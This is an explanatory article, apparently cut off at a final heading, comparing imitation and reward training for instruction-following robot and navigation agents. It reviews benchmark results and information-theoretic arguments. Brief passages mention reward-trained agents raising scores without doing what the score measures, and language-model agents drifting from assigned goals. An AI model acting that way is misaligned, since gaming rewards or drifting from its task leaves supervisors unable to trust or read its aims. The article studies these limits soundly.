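# Do imitation-trained agents follow instructions more faithfully than reward-trained ones?

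## Two ways to train an agent to follow instructions

An instruction-following agent is a computer system that acts on requests made in ordinary language, such as a robot arm that fetches a cup or a chatbot that shortens a letter to a specified length. Engineers train these agents with two kinds of signal. In imitation training, the agent learns to reproduce recorded actions or answers, given the instruction and the situation in which they occurred. In reward training, or reinforcement learning, the agent tries its own actions, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, made an early comparison of the two, using a neural network that moved blocks around a simulated board in response to typed requests. Most current systems learn from both signals, so the useful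 question is which signal brings the agent's interpretation of an instruction closer to what the speaker meant.

### The policy and its two objectives

Training with either signal adjusts a policy, usually a neural network, that gives the probability π(a | o, l) of each action a, given the observation o and the instruction l. For a robot, the observation is typically a camera image and the action a small movement of the arm. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a pretrained vision-and-language model adapted to output robot or navigation actions.

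Suppose a table holds a mug and a bowl, and the instruction is either "pick up the mug" or "pick up the bowl". The camera image is the same in both cases, and only the instruction l differs.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest imitation training, starts from recordings of pickups, each with its instruction, and adjusts the network to

maximise Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, l), summed over every step t of every recording.

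Maximising this expression makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning applied to a pretrained model. *ViSurf* (2025) uses the same expression with the sign reversed, as a negative log-likelihood to minimise.

Reward training needs a score R(s, l) for the state of the world s under the instruction l. On the example table it could be 1 when the gripper holds the named object in the air and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network to

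maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, l) ], averaged over episodes that the agent itself produces.

The discount factor γ makes a later reward worth a little less than an early one. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on a pick-and-place task, both by imitation and by reward. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for putting it in the right place. A reward may also use information that the agent lacks. Misra and colleagues computed theirs from the exact positions of the blocks, while the agent had only an image. For language models, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer meets a stated condition, or from a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer.

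The two objectives are similar. Behavioural cloning raises log π(a | o, l) for recorded actions only, and gives them all the same weight. A common form of reward training also raises log π(a | o, l), but multiplies each term by an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the agent's usual result. The main difference is in how they use the instruction. In cloning, it matters only as far as it helps to predict what the demonstrator did. In reward training it also affects the reward, so the same lift of the mug can earn 1 after one instruction and 0 after another.

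### What counts as a faithful reading

If the robot lifts the mug whenever it sees this table, an examiner who only ever types "pick up the mug" will record a perfect score. The examiner can't tell from that score whether the robot uses the sentence.

To follow instructions faithfully, an agent must change its behaviour when the instruction changes (sensitivity), and in the way the speaker meant (adherence). The robot that always lifts the mug passes its evaluation but meets neither requirement, since it still lifts the mug when asked for the bowl. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports a similar failure. When researchers replaced the request to put the salad dressing in a basket with a meaningless string of letters, the robot still went for the salad dressing along nearly the same path.

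An agent can also be sensitive to its instructions without following them, and this sensitivity is easy to mistake for understanding. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four robot policies on scenes with several objects within reach. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut one policy's success at the original task from 98.2% to 64.9%, so the words had some effect. But when the new instruction named a different object in the scene, the same policy still headed for the old object in 86.5% of trials and for the newly named one in 13.0%. The other three policies chose the named object in under 2% of trials. Jiang and colleagues could recover the name of the requested object from the networks' internal activity, although this information rarely determined which object the arm went to.

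"As the speaker meant" is the harder half of the definition, because speakers mean more than they type. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) count both explicit intentions, such as the instruction itself, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful. A speaker may also care how the agent does the job, such as whether a robot grasps an object by the handle or moves around a bowl. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it. Correcting how robots did a task while they were doing it generally did not improve success, and frequent corrections made it much worse. These robots may be using the instruction as little more than a label that selects a task.

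### Misreading and lack of skill

A robot that is told to pick up a mug, reaches for it and drops it has interpreted the instruction correctly but failed at the grasp. A success rate counts this the same as reaching for a bowl, even though the two failures need different fixes.

Some recent benchmarks score choosing the right object separately from completing the task. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes in which the robot could lift any of several objects but only one fits the instruction. Half the score is for reaching the right object and half is for lifting it. One policy reached the right object relatively often but rarely completed the lift. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports both the success rate and a "grounding rate", the share of trials in which the gripper touches the named object. On one set of tasks, a policy scored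 70.9% on grounding and 34.4% on success. A reader who saw only the success rate would wrongly conclude that the robot ignores its instructions about two times in three.

The distinction between understanding an instruction and carrying it out matters even more when comparing training signals, because practice improves skill. When Liu and colleagues tested robots on an unfamiliar object, the imitation-trained robot kept trying to grasp the object after it was already holding it, while the reward-trained robot lifted it and finished the task. The reward-trained robot did better, but the difference has little to do with understanding the instruction. The block-moving results are ambiguous in the same way. Misra and colleagues measured how far the blocks ended up from their correct positions, and found a mean error of 3.60 block widths with their reward method and 4.65 with supervised learning.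 But their agent often came near the goal and failed to stop, and it used all 40 permitted steps 55.2% of the time. The distance alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the instruction or failed to stop.

### The case for each signal

The best argument for imitation is that the people in the recordings understood the requests. Someone who hands over a bowl when asked has worked out what the speaker wanted and found it, and the recorded movements reflect that understanding even if nobody could write it down as a rule. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group made this argument in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), using 610,608 recorded episodes in which one person improvised a request in a virtual playroom and another carried it out. The people giving the requests produced 320,144 different utterances, and it is hard to imagine programming a score for each one.

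The group also argued that recordings of people are more useful than human judgments for training a beginner, because they are informative from the start. If an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a human judge has to watch about a thousand attempts before seeing a success, and until then every verdict is the same and the agent learns nothing from them. But people can misunderstand instructions too. In one playroom episode, a player who was presumably thinking of a red aeroplane asked for "the object next to the magenta table", and the partner lifted a blue keyboard that also stood near it. The episode counted as a success. An agent that copies the partner learns a reasonable reading of the words, though in this case probably not the one the speaker meant.

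The argument for reward starts from the fact that recordings don't mark which errors matter. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that likelihood training does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms. On the example table, the choice between mug and bowl may occupy only a few steps of a recording, and cloning adds the error on those steps to the error on every small turn of the wrist. A reward for lifting the named object depends entirely on that choice.

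Reward-based training also scores the agent's own actions. A cloned agent learns from situations its demonstrators faced, and a mistake may put it in one that none of them encountered. DeepMind's team addressed this problem in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), two years after the playroom study. Human raters watched recorded episodes, many of them showing a cloned agent, and marked moments of progress and mistakes. A network trained on about five million of these marks then supplied the reward. In one episode, a person had asked for a row of yellow fruits, and the reward dropped when the agent grabbed a red one. Behavioural cloning has no such penalty because it never scores the agent's own attempts.

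Stiennon and colleagues reported the most striking early results in favour of reward training. People preferred a reward-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. This is good evidence that a reward can reflect which errors people care about, but because the task was always to summarise, it is only weak evidence about how well reward-trained models interpret varied instructions.

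Both arguments have a gap. An agent that copies someone who understands the instructions may not learn to understand them itself if the scene alone is enough to predict what that person did, and a reward-trained agent can raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

### What an instruction reveals about an agent's aim

A person supervising an agent often knows little about its aim beyond the instruction it received. If the agent follows instructions faithfully, the instruction is good evidence of that aim. If it lifts the mug whatever it is told, then "pick up the mug" doesn't explain its behaviour, and the supervisor won't notice the mistake until someone asks for the bowl.

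There is also some reason for caution about inferring a language-model agent's aim from its instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent told to reach a goal also picked up a key that served no purpose in 17% of its runs. When two paths were open and one held such a key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports cases in which agents switched goals during a simulation and, when researchers asked what they were pursuing, named a mixture of the assigned goal and a competing one. Neither study compares training signals, but both suggest that the inference from instruction to aim needs checking. Before giving an agent an important task, it would help to know whether one training signal makes that inference safer.

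### Where demonstrations come from

The argument from human understanding holds only when a human read the instruction and then acted, but the term "imitation data" also covers many other kinds of data.

Planning programs produce much of the imitation data. *ALFRED* (2019) pairs 25,743 written directives with 8,055 demonstrations of household tasks, all generated by a planner with access to hidden information about the scene. Paid annotators then watched videos of the finished tasks and described what they saw, according to *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025). The directives fit the actions, but nobody had to interpret them to produce the demonstrations. Misra and colleagues combined human-written instructions with computed shortest paths. They checked 100 instructions and found that 92 described only where the block should end up. When an instruction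 also specifies a route, the computed path may go against it. Liu and colleagues also took their imitation data from a motion planner.

Training demonstrations often come from a mixture of people and programs. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 20 to 50 demonstrations per task from people steering a real robot, then used a program to turn them into 1,000 simulated ones. Language models often imitate other language models, so any understanding carried by that data is second-hand. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the imitation stage of one version of the open model Olmo 3 used about 2.2 million examples, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources.

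### The warm start

The term "reward-trained" also needs qualifying, because most agents called that had a warm start, a stage of imitation training before the reward training. Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors and only then applied a reward. Stiennon and colleagues did the same for summaries, and added a penalty that grows as the reward-trained policy drifts from the imitation-trained one, so the demonstrations continued to influence the policy after the first stage.

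In robotics, the practical reason to train on demonstrations before rewards is speed. Liu and colleagues warmed up their model with 140 demonstrations, which cut the interaction it needed by about half. Without this warm-up the model eventually reached a similar level, but it had already been pretrained on a large collection of robot demonstrations. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same kind of warmed-up model. Shi and colleagues found that demonstrations mattered much more. When they left the simulated demonstrations out of the first stage, success in simulation was still close to zero after more than three million steps of reward training.

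A typical experiment compares an agent trained only by imitation with one trained first by imitation and then with rewards. Some experiments with language models are exceptions. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes a separate track that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without the usual fine-tuning on example answers, and one variant targets instruction following. But that base model had already been pretrained on about six trillion tokens of text, so it had learned to continue existing text before its reward training began.

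## How to test whether an agent follows its instruction

A success rate shows whether an agent uses its instruction only if the scene leaves the instruction something to decide. In many robot datasets each arrangement of objects comes with a single task, so recognising the arrangement is enough to succeed. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measured this with "scene entropy", the average uncertainty about the task for someone who has seen only the starting scene:

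H = −Σₛ p(s) Σₜ p(t | s) log₂ p(t | s)

Here p(s) is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene s, and p(t | s) is the share of those that carry out task t. If every scene has only one task, H is 0 bits and the instruction is redundant. A scene that 16 tasks share equally has 4 bits. LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark widely used in robot studies, has 0.880 bits across four suites of tasks. Nearly all of that comes from one suite, Goal, in which ten tasks share a scene. On most of the other suites, a robot could score well while hardly using the instruction.

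Navigation tests have the same weakness. An agent succeeds if it stops near the destination, which it may reach by following visual cues or continuing in the same direction, without using the instruction. Scores for keeping to the described path don't rule this out either. To test whether the agent uses the instruction, researchers have to change the instruction and keep everything else the same.

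### Removing, rewording and corrupting the instruction

The simplest test is to delete the instruction. If the agent does just as well without it, the agent didn't need it. *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* (Yang, Majumdar and Lee, 2023) recounts an early finding of this kind, in which navigation agents still succeeded fairly often after experimenters masked every visual object that the instructions mentioned.

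A drop in performance is harder to interpret. In RoboFollow's scenes, π0.5, an openly available VLA, chose correctly 55.7% of the time on average with its instructions and 12.3% with an empty one. The instructions clearly affected its choices, but a robot that treats each sentence as a code number for a task would also fail without that sentence. An empty instruction may also lower performance simply because the network rarely received one in training.

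If a test only rewords the instruction, the right behaviour stays the same, so an agent that ignores the words entirely gets full marks. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions of two robot policies in five ways and measured the effect on the predicted movements. Both policies reacted little to synonyms and to more general words, such as "fruit" for "apple". They reacted strongly to an empty instruction and most of all to reversed directions, such as "right" for "left". But they also reacted little when the new noun named an object that was not in the scene, so their tolerance for synonyms is not good evidence of understanding.

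Replacing words with wrong or meaningless ones is a harder test. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the nouns with random ones on LIBERO's Spatial suite, π0.5's success rate barely changed, from 98.8% to 99.0%. An unrelated sentence cut it to 66.4% on that suite, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal suite. The same model can therefore seem insensitive to language or heavily reliant on it, depending on how many tasks share a scene.

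Corrupting an instruction can show whether an agent's behavior depends on it, but not whether the agent follows it, because a meaningless sentence has no correct response to compare with. Wulff and Cangelosi's results have this limit too, since they scored every prediction against the original demonstration. In navigation, a corrupted instruction may describe a route that doesn't exist.

### Counterfactual instructions

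A counterfactual instruction replaces the original with a different request that is also feasible in the same situation. If the experimenter knows the correct actions for both instructions, they can check whether the agent's behaviour shifts toward the correct actions for the new one. The LIBERO-CF benchmark does this for tabletop robots.

Yang and colleagues built an early version of this test for navigation. They made the agent follow part of a recorded route, then compared its action probabilities with and without an added phrase such as "turn right and walk forward". Where it stopped, at least one exit had to fit the phrase and at least two others had to be available, so that the agent couldn't comply by default.

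Their main subject was HAMT, an agent trained jointly with imitation and reward. Without an added directional phrase, it stopped about 65% of the time, which was reasonable because it had no instruction left to follow. With one, it stopped about 19% of the time, and its probabilities shifted towards the named direction. It kept some probability on going forward whatever the phrase, which is consistent with the many nearly straight moves in its training routes. HAMT did respond to directions, but we can't tell from a single agent trained with both signals whether imitation or reward produced that response.

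### NavBind: two instructions at one fork

*NAVBIND* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to four recent navigation models. It pairs recorded routes through the same building that follow the same path to a fork and then separate. It cuts each instruction at the fork, using existing annotations that link each phrase to a part of the route. The first part, P, describes the route up to the fork. The second part describes the route after it, and can be swapped for the second part of the other route's instruction.

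At one fork, for example, P + A might tell the agent to turn left and P + B to continue up the stairs. The agent can follow either instruction, and the recorded routes supply the correct next actions for each. It reaches the fork with the same history, position and camera view in both cases. The shared stretch has to be long enough to determine which way the agent is facing, because the meaning of "turn left" depends on it. The method produced 3,252 forks from 1,648 pairs of routes.

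At each fork, Sun and colleagues compared up to four actions, each of them forward, left, right or stop. They first checked whether the model produced the same sequence under both instructions. But an instruction can shift a model's probabilities without changing the action it finally picks, so they also measured how probable the correct actions were. Let G_A be the correct sequence for branch A, made up of N action tokens z₁ to z_N, and let h be the history. The average negative log-likelihood of G_A under instruction A is

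L(G_A | A) = −(1/N) Σₖ log p(zₖ | P + A, h, z₁ … zₖ₋₁).

A low value means that the model gave the correct actions a high probability. Sun and colleagues then scored each sequence under both instructions and took the differences:

d_A = L(G_A | B) − L(G_A | A)

d_B = L(G_B | A) − L(G_B | B)

d̄ = ½ (d_A + d_B), averaged over all forks.

Each difference is the value of L under the wrong instruction minus its value under the right one. If the right instruction makes the correct actions more probable, it lowers L, and the difference is positive. Zero means the instruction had no net effect, and a negative value means that asking for a branch made its actions less likely. Suppose a model gives "left" a probability of 0.3 when told to climb the stairs and 0.6 when told to turn left. That action contributes log 0.6 − log 0.3, or about 0.69. A general bias toward turning left adds nothing, because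 it is the same under both instructions and cancels out.

| Model | Reported navigation success | Same actions under both instructions | Mean difference d̄ | Forks where both differences were positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.79% | 0.0127 | 29.15% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.41% | 0.8360 | 80.38% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.75% | 0.3643 | 72.88% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.49% | 0.4411 | 70.60% |

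Uni-NaVid had the highest navigation success and was the least responsive to its instructions. Its mean difference of 0.0127 means the right instruction made each correct action only about 1.3% more probable, in relative terms, compared with about 2.3 times as probable for StreamVLN. The last column gives the share of forks where both sequences became more probable under their own instructions. Uni-NaVid reached 29.15%, while two independent coin flips would give 25%.

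JanusVLN and FutureNav changed their actions more often than StreamVLN did, and counting changes alone would have ranked FutureNav first. But both models' probabilities moved less towards the correct actions than StreamVLN's did. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two models may predict actions with less confidence, so that a small shift is enough to change the choice.

StreamVLN's responsiveness also varied, with a mean difference of 1.0135 when the two branches required opposite turns and 0.7426 when the choice was between going forward and turning left. The mean difference fell from 0.8904 to 0.7660 as the description of the completed route grew longer. StreamVLN also assigned higher probability to the correct actions with original instructions than with recombined ones. This gap was larger on routes from its training data, which suggests that it had partly memorised which instruction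 goes with which route.

The test covers only a few steps, so it would miss an agent that takes the wrong branch and later corrects itself. Some recombined instructions may also read awkwardly where the two parts meet. These problems could weaken every model's response, but they don't easily explain why Uni-NaVid responded so much less than StreamVLN to the same 3,252 pairs.

### How the four navigation models were trained

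The largest gap in the table is between two models that both learned from examples of correct actions, so the results don't compare imitation with reward. *Uni-NaVid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained its model on 3.6 million navigation samples and 2.3 million samples of video question answering and captioning. *StreamVLN* (Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2025) first fine-tuned its model on correct routes, then let it navigate while a shortest-path program supplied the right actions in the situations it reached. It added 240,000 of these corrections to the training data. This method, DAgger, is still imitation, but it covers some of the mistakes that ordinary demonstrations leave out.

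*FutureNav* (2026) combines action prediction with three other objectives about how the surroundings change as the agent moves. *JanusVLN* (2025) reports that additional training data raised success on one benchmark from 52.8% to 60.5%. The four models also differ in how they store what they have seen and in how many actions they predict at once. Sun and colleagues tested the released versions as they were, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The corrections StreamVLN received are only one possible reason for its better result.

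### RoboFollow: wrong choice or failed movement

Guo and colleagues took a different approach with robot arms and made the training scenes ambiguous from the start. Their 75 training tasks share six starting scenes, which raises scene entropy to 3.782 bits. The tasks involve spatial relations, object properties, constraints on the path of the movement, and simple logic such as "not" and "if". Each trained policy then faces four levels of test:

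- L0 uses the same kinds of scene and instruction as training.
- L1 keeps the instruction but swaps the positions of objects.
- L2 keeps the layout but recombines familiar words into new instructions.
- L3 changes both.

Each test has two main scores. The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the correct object, waypoint or logical branch at each stage, and the execution score measures whether it completes that stage. A fifth of the score depends on the robot doing nothing unrelated after it finishes.

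Guo and colleagues fine-tuned nine policies on 3,750 demonstrations. For spatial relations, L1 differed from L0 only in that objects had traded places. π0.5's intent score fell from 99.1% at L0 to 45.5% at L1, and its predecessor π0's fell from 98.2% to 0.0%. π0.5's execution score fell by about as much as its intent score, from 98.5% to 43.8%, so it could generally still perform the movements but chose the wrong targets. Another policy, GR00T N1.6, had more trouble with the movements. On object properties, it scored 70.9% for intent and 51.2% for execution even at L0.

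On the object-property tasks, doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised π0.5's intent scores at every level but didn't narrow the gap between L0 and L2, which was 54.9 percentage points before and 55.8 after. Training on five wordings of each instruction instead of one raised the L3 score from 41.5% to 53.0%, with no consistent gain at L2. Guo and colleagues didn't test more varied training layouts, which seem the most obvious remedy for failures at L1. Their study also has no reward-trained policy for comparison.

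### Looking inside the network

Behavioural tests can show that an agent chose the wrong object without showing why. The agent may not have encoded the instruction properly, or it may have encoded the instruction but let it have too little effect on the choice.

Many researchers begin with attention maps. When an agent's network combines information from different parts of the input, attention weights record how strongly each part counts. A map of these weights can highlight the word "mug" or the part of the image that shows the mug. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, tested whether the highlighted words were the ones behind the agent's decision. They erased the words that an explanation method ranked highest, forced the agent along its original path, and checked whether its next decision changed. They concluded that attention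 maps did not faithfully explain the agents' decisions.

*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) reports a similar gap in a robot model, Motus. The model's action generator gave high attention weight to one stream of information, but the part of that stream that depended on the instruction did not explain the differences in action. A high attention weight shows that the network uses a source, but that source may supply much the same information whatever the instruction.

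Decoding tests whether a network's internal activity contains particular information, such as which object the instruction names. Researchers record the activity and train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict that information from it. Jiang and colleagues' probes identified the named object with almost perfect accuracy, even though the name rarely affected what their robots did. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the probes used activity at the positions of the instruction's words, where the object's name had entered the network. Jiang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on robot data made this activity vary more with the scene and less with the requested object, although they don't claim that this caused the robots' failures.

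A robot policy can also fail to use what its underlying model knows about a scene. Guo and colleagues asked a stronger vision-and-language model, Qwen3-VL, 20 questions about the objects in one of their scenes, and it answered 19 correctly. A robot policy built on that model had an intent score of only 14.8% at L3.

Researchers have to intervene to find out what governs an agent's action. In activation patching, they copy part of the agent's internal activity from one run into another and measure how its behaviour changes. In an example from *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), the first run has an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. In the second run, the fruits are swapped and the instruction is to pick up the banana, so the arm should go left both times.

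The experimenter then copies the activity at the word "banana" from the second run into the first. If that activity represents which object to fetch, the arm should turn right, towards the banana in the first scene. If it represents where to go, the arm should still go left. A score E measures how far the robot's path shifts, from 0 for no shift to 1 for a full shift to the path it takes when asked for the other object.

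In three vision-language-action models (VLAs), copying the noun's activity from an early layer could redirect the arm to the other object. Activity at later text positions carried the location instead. The researchers tested only 13 pairs of objects in two positions, and only at the first moment of each episode. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes extending the test to whole episodes by replacing the activity at every step.

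### When an instruction triggers a memorised movement

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, studied six VLAs with both behavioural tests and interventions. They recorded where the gripper first closed. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction, five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object itself. The sixth, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

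Zhang and colleagues then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA still went to the original target's position every time, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200 episodes, so these three were following the scene. In the other three models, the new object's name triggered a memorised movement. They went to where that object had stood during training, even though another object was now there. π0 did this in 197 of 200 episodes, π0-FAST in 191 and π0.5 in 157.

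A test that checks only whether behaviour changes would count this as following the instruction. The finding also makes some earlier results harder to interpret. In the LIBERO tasks that Jiang and colleagues used, the target is always in one of two positions, so some robots that seemed to ignore a new request and head for the old object may have been heading for the remembered position of the new one.

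π0.5 nevertheless had information about where the object was. When the object moved, the attention from its name moved with it, and averaged 6.4 times the level for the image as a whole. Since attention is weak evidence of use, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes by which the instruction could affect the arm. In one, the image-processing part of the network reads the instruction and passes on what it finds. In the other, the action-generating part reads the instruction directly.

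By a stricter count that excluded ambiguous cases, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, so the model had been using the image. Blocking the direct route from the words raised it to 64, so that route had been sending the arm to the old position. In the original scenes, the robot reached its target in 199 of 200 episodes even without the direct route. Both routes send the arm to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary testing would never reveal the conflict.

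Neither block helped π0, whose attention hadn't followed the moved object. The two robots usually made the same mistake, but only π0.5 seems to have located the object. Zhang and colleagues then strengthened π0.5's image route and suppressed its direct route without retraining the model. This raised its success rate on a set of tasks with moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

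## Why imitation-trained agents can ignore the words

In behavioural cloning, the instruction helps a policy only as far as it improves the prediction of the recorded action. If the scene already reveals the task, the improvement is small, and a policy can come close to the best possible loss without using the words. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a short argument from information theory to show how small the improvement can be.

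### The most that reading can save

The cloning loss is the average of −log π(a | o, l) over the recorded actions. No policy can push it below the conditional entropy H(a | o, l), which is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows both the observation and the instruction. For a policy that sees only the scene, the limit is H(a | o). The difference between the two limits is the most that reading can save:

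H(a | o) − H(a | o, l) = I(a; l | o)

The right-hand side, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the instruction reveals about the action to someone who already sees the scene. The action reveals exactly as much about the instruction, which gives a second way to write it:

I(a; l | o) = H(l | o) − H(l | o, a) ≤ H(l | o)

The inequality holds because the entropy of an instruction can't be negative. H(l | o) is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who sees only the scene. It is a close relative of the scene entropy that Guo and colleagues measured, although they counted tasks rather than sentences and looked only at starting scenes. If H(l | o) is at most some small number ε, then

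H(a | o, l) ≤ H(a | o) ≤ H(a | o, l) + ε

The best policy that sees only the scene therefore has a loss at most ε above that of the best policy that also reads.

Suppose the instruction determines whether the robot lifts the mug or the bowl from the table. A policy that uses the instruction can then predict the choice with certainty, for a loss of 0. The best policy that ignores the instruction gives the mug a probability p equal to its share of the recordings, and its average loss on that choice is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Using the instruction therefore reduces the loss by 0.693 nats (one bit) if half the recordings are of the mug, by 0.199 nats with a 95/5 split, and by only 0.056 nats with a 99/1 split. In the last case, a robot that always lifts the mug matches 99% of the recordings but fails every request for the bowl.

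Even the 0.693-nat saving comes from a single choice, while the loss adds up the errors on every movement in the recording. Once the arm is halfway to the mug, the image shows where it is heading, so the instruction adds almost no information about the remaining steps.

Xu and colleagues assume that H(l | o), the entropy of the instruction given the observation, is small in most robot datasets. Each recording pairs many images with one instruction, and recordings of different tasks rarely contain similar images. If a drawer is in view, for example, the instruction is probably to open or close it. The extreme case is a language model trained with a prompt that never changes, where the entropy is exactly zero.

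The inequality shows that a policy can ignore the words with only a small increase in loss. It doesn't show that training will produce such a policy, because if reading the words reduces the loss at all, the policy with the lowest loss still reads them. Xu and colleagues fill this gap by arguing that a rule based on the scene alone is simpler, and that training tends to drift towards it when the action-generating part of the network starts from random values. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how networks learn, which only experiments can settle.

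### Robots trained without instructions

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a robot policy can do without instructions by training the same VLA with them and with them hidden. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the version without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the ordinary version 47.8%.

The results on LIBERO depended on the suite. Without instructions, the policy succeeded 90.2% of the time on Spatial, 99.6% on Object and 86.0% on Long, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% with them. On Goal, where ten tasks share a scene, the success rate was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them. The inequality predicts this pattern. The Goal result also shows that behavioural cloning can teach a policy to use its instructions when the scene alone doesn't identify the task, at least for instructions in its training data.

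In a third test, Lian and colleagues trained one policy with instructions and one without on two large collections of real-robot recordings, Bridge and Fractal. The loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without, which they call comparable. When they tested both policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings, the one without instructions almost never succeeded. They take this as evidence that visual shortcuts fail in new surroundings. But the policy trained with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time on the same tasks, so it must have been using its instructions to some extent. The difference in loss may therefore matter more than it seems.

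### When the instruction conflicts with a familiar scene

A policy may use its instructions even when it could do without them. Fang and colleagues tested policies trained with instructions by removing the words at test time. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate on LIBERO fell only from 97.1% to 69.1%, but its success rate on the Goal suite fell to 10.0%. Average success fell from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5 and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.

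Fang and colleagues then built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 counterfactual tasks in LIBERO's scenes. Some target an object that had only been part of the background, some require several steps, and some involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data. For each trial, they recorded whether the robot went for the requested object and whether it went for the one from the original training task.

| Policy | Touched the requested object | Touched the old training object | Completed the requested task | Completed the old task |
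|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A gripper can touch both objects in one trial, so the first two columns can total more than 100%. Clumsiness can't be the main explanation, because the last column shows that the robots usually completed a task nobody had asked for. The π0 results also show that a larger drop in a deletion test doesn't guarantee better instruction following. Removing the words hurt π0's performance far more than π0.5's, yet π0 followed new requests slightly less often.

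The familiar object seems to be a large part of the problem. When Fang and colleagues removed it from the scenes of one suite and kept the instructions the same, average success across the three policies doubled from 20% to 40%. The share of trials in which the robot touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. Some of that gain may come from having fewer objects to bump into. Still, the robots must often have had enough skill and understanding of the words to do the new task, but the familiar object drew them away from it.

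In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested which parts of an instruction π0.5 neglects. They wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes, and π0.5's success rate fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones. It succeeded 29.3% of the time when the new instruction named a different object to pick up, with rates on individual tasks ranging from 0% to 80%, but failed all 260 attempts when the instruction named a different destination.

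### Amplifying the effect of the words

If the words do affect the robot's movement but too weakly, one remedy is to exaggerate their effect. Fang and colleagues' method, counterfactual action guidance, computes the movement twice, once with the instruction and once without, and combines the results:

a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1 this is the ordinary policy, and a larger ω increases the effect of the instruction. Suppose the arm would move 10 millimetres left, towards the mug, without an instruction, and only 2 millimetres left with the instruction "pick up the bowl". The instruction has shifted the movement 8 millimetres to the right, which is not enough to change its direction. With ω = 1.5 the shift grows to 12 millimetres, and the arm moves 2 millimetres right, towards the bowl. If the instruction does not change the movement at all, increasing ω has no effect.

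The simplest version computes a_without by deleting the instruction and needs no further training. On LIBERO-CF, it raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and its success rate from 13.2% to 16.8%. A second version, which uses a separate policy trained on images alone, raised these rates to 46.3% and 21.7%, but π0.5 still touched the old training object in 52.2% of trials. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, which had responded least to the words, rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%. On a real robot arm, the second version raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 17.2 percentage points.

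Image generators use a similar technique, and developers usually train them for it by dropping the text from some examples. When Fang and colleagues tried this with π0.5, its rate of touching the requested object on one suite fell from 39.3% to 9.5%. The shortcut argument could explain the drop, since each example without text further trains the policy to act without instructions.

Guidance also needs a sensible movement to start from. Guo and colleagues applied it to π0.5 in scenes that each supported many tasks. Even on familiar scenes and instructions, the intent score fell from 93.6% to 55.9% at ω = 1.2 and to 43.6% at ω = 1.5. In such scenes, a policy without an instruction can only guess among the tasks, so the difference between its movements with and without the instruction reflects that guess as much as the words.

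### Comparing with a policy that sees only the scene

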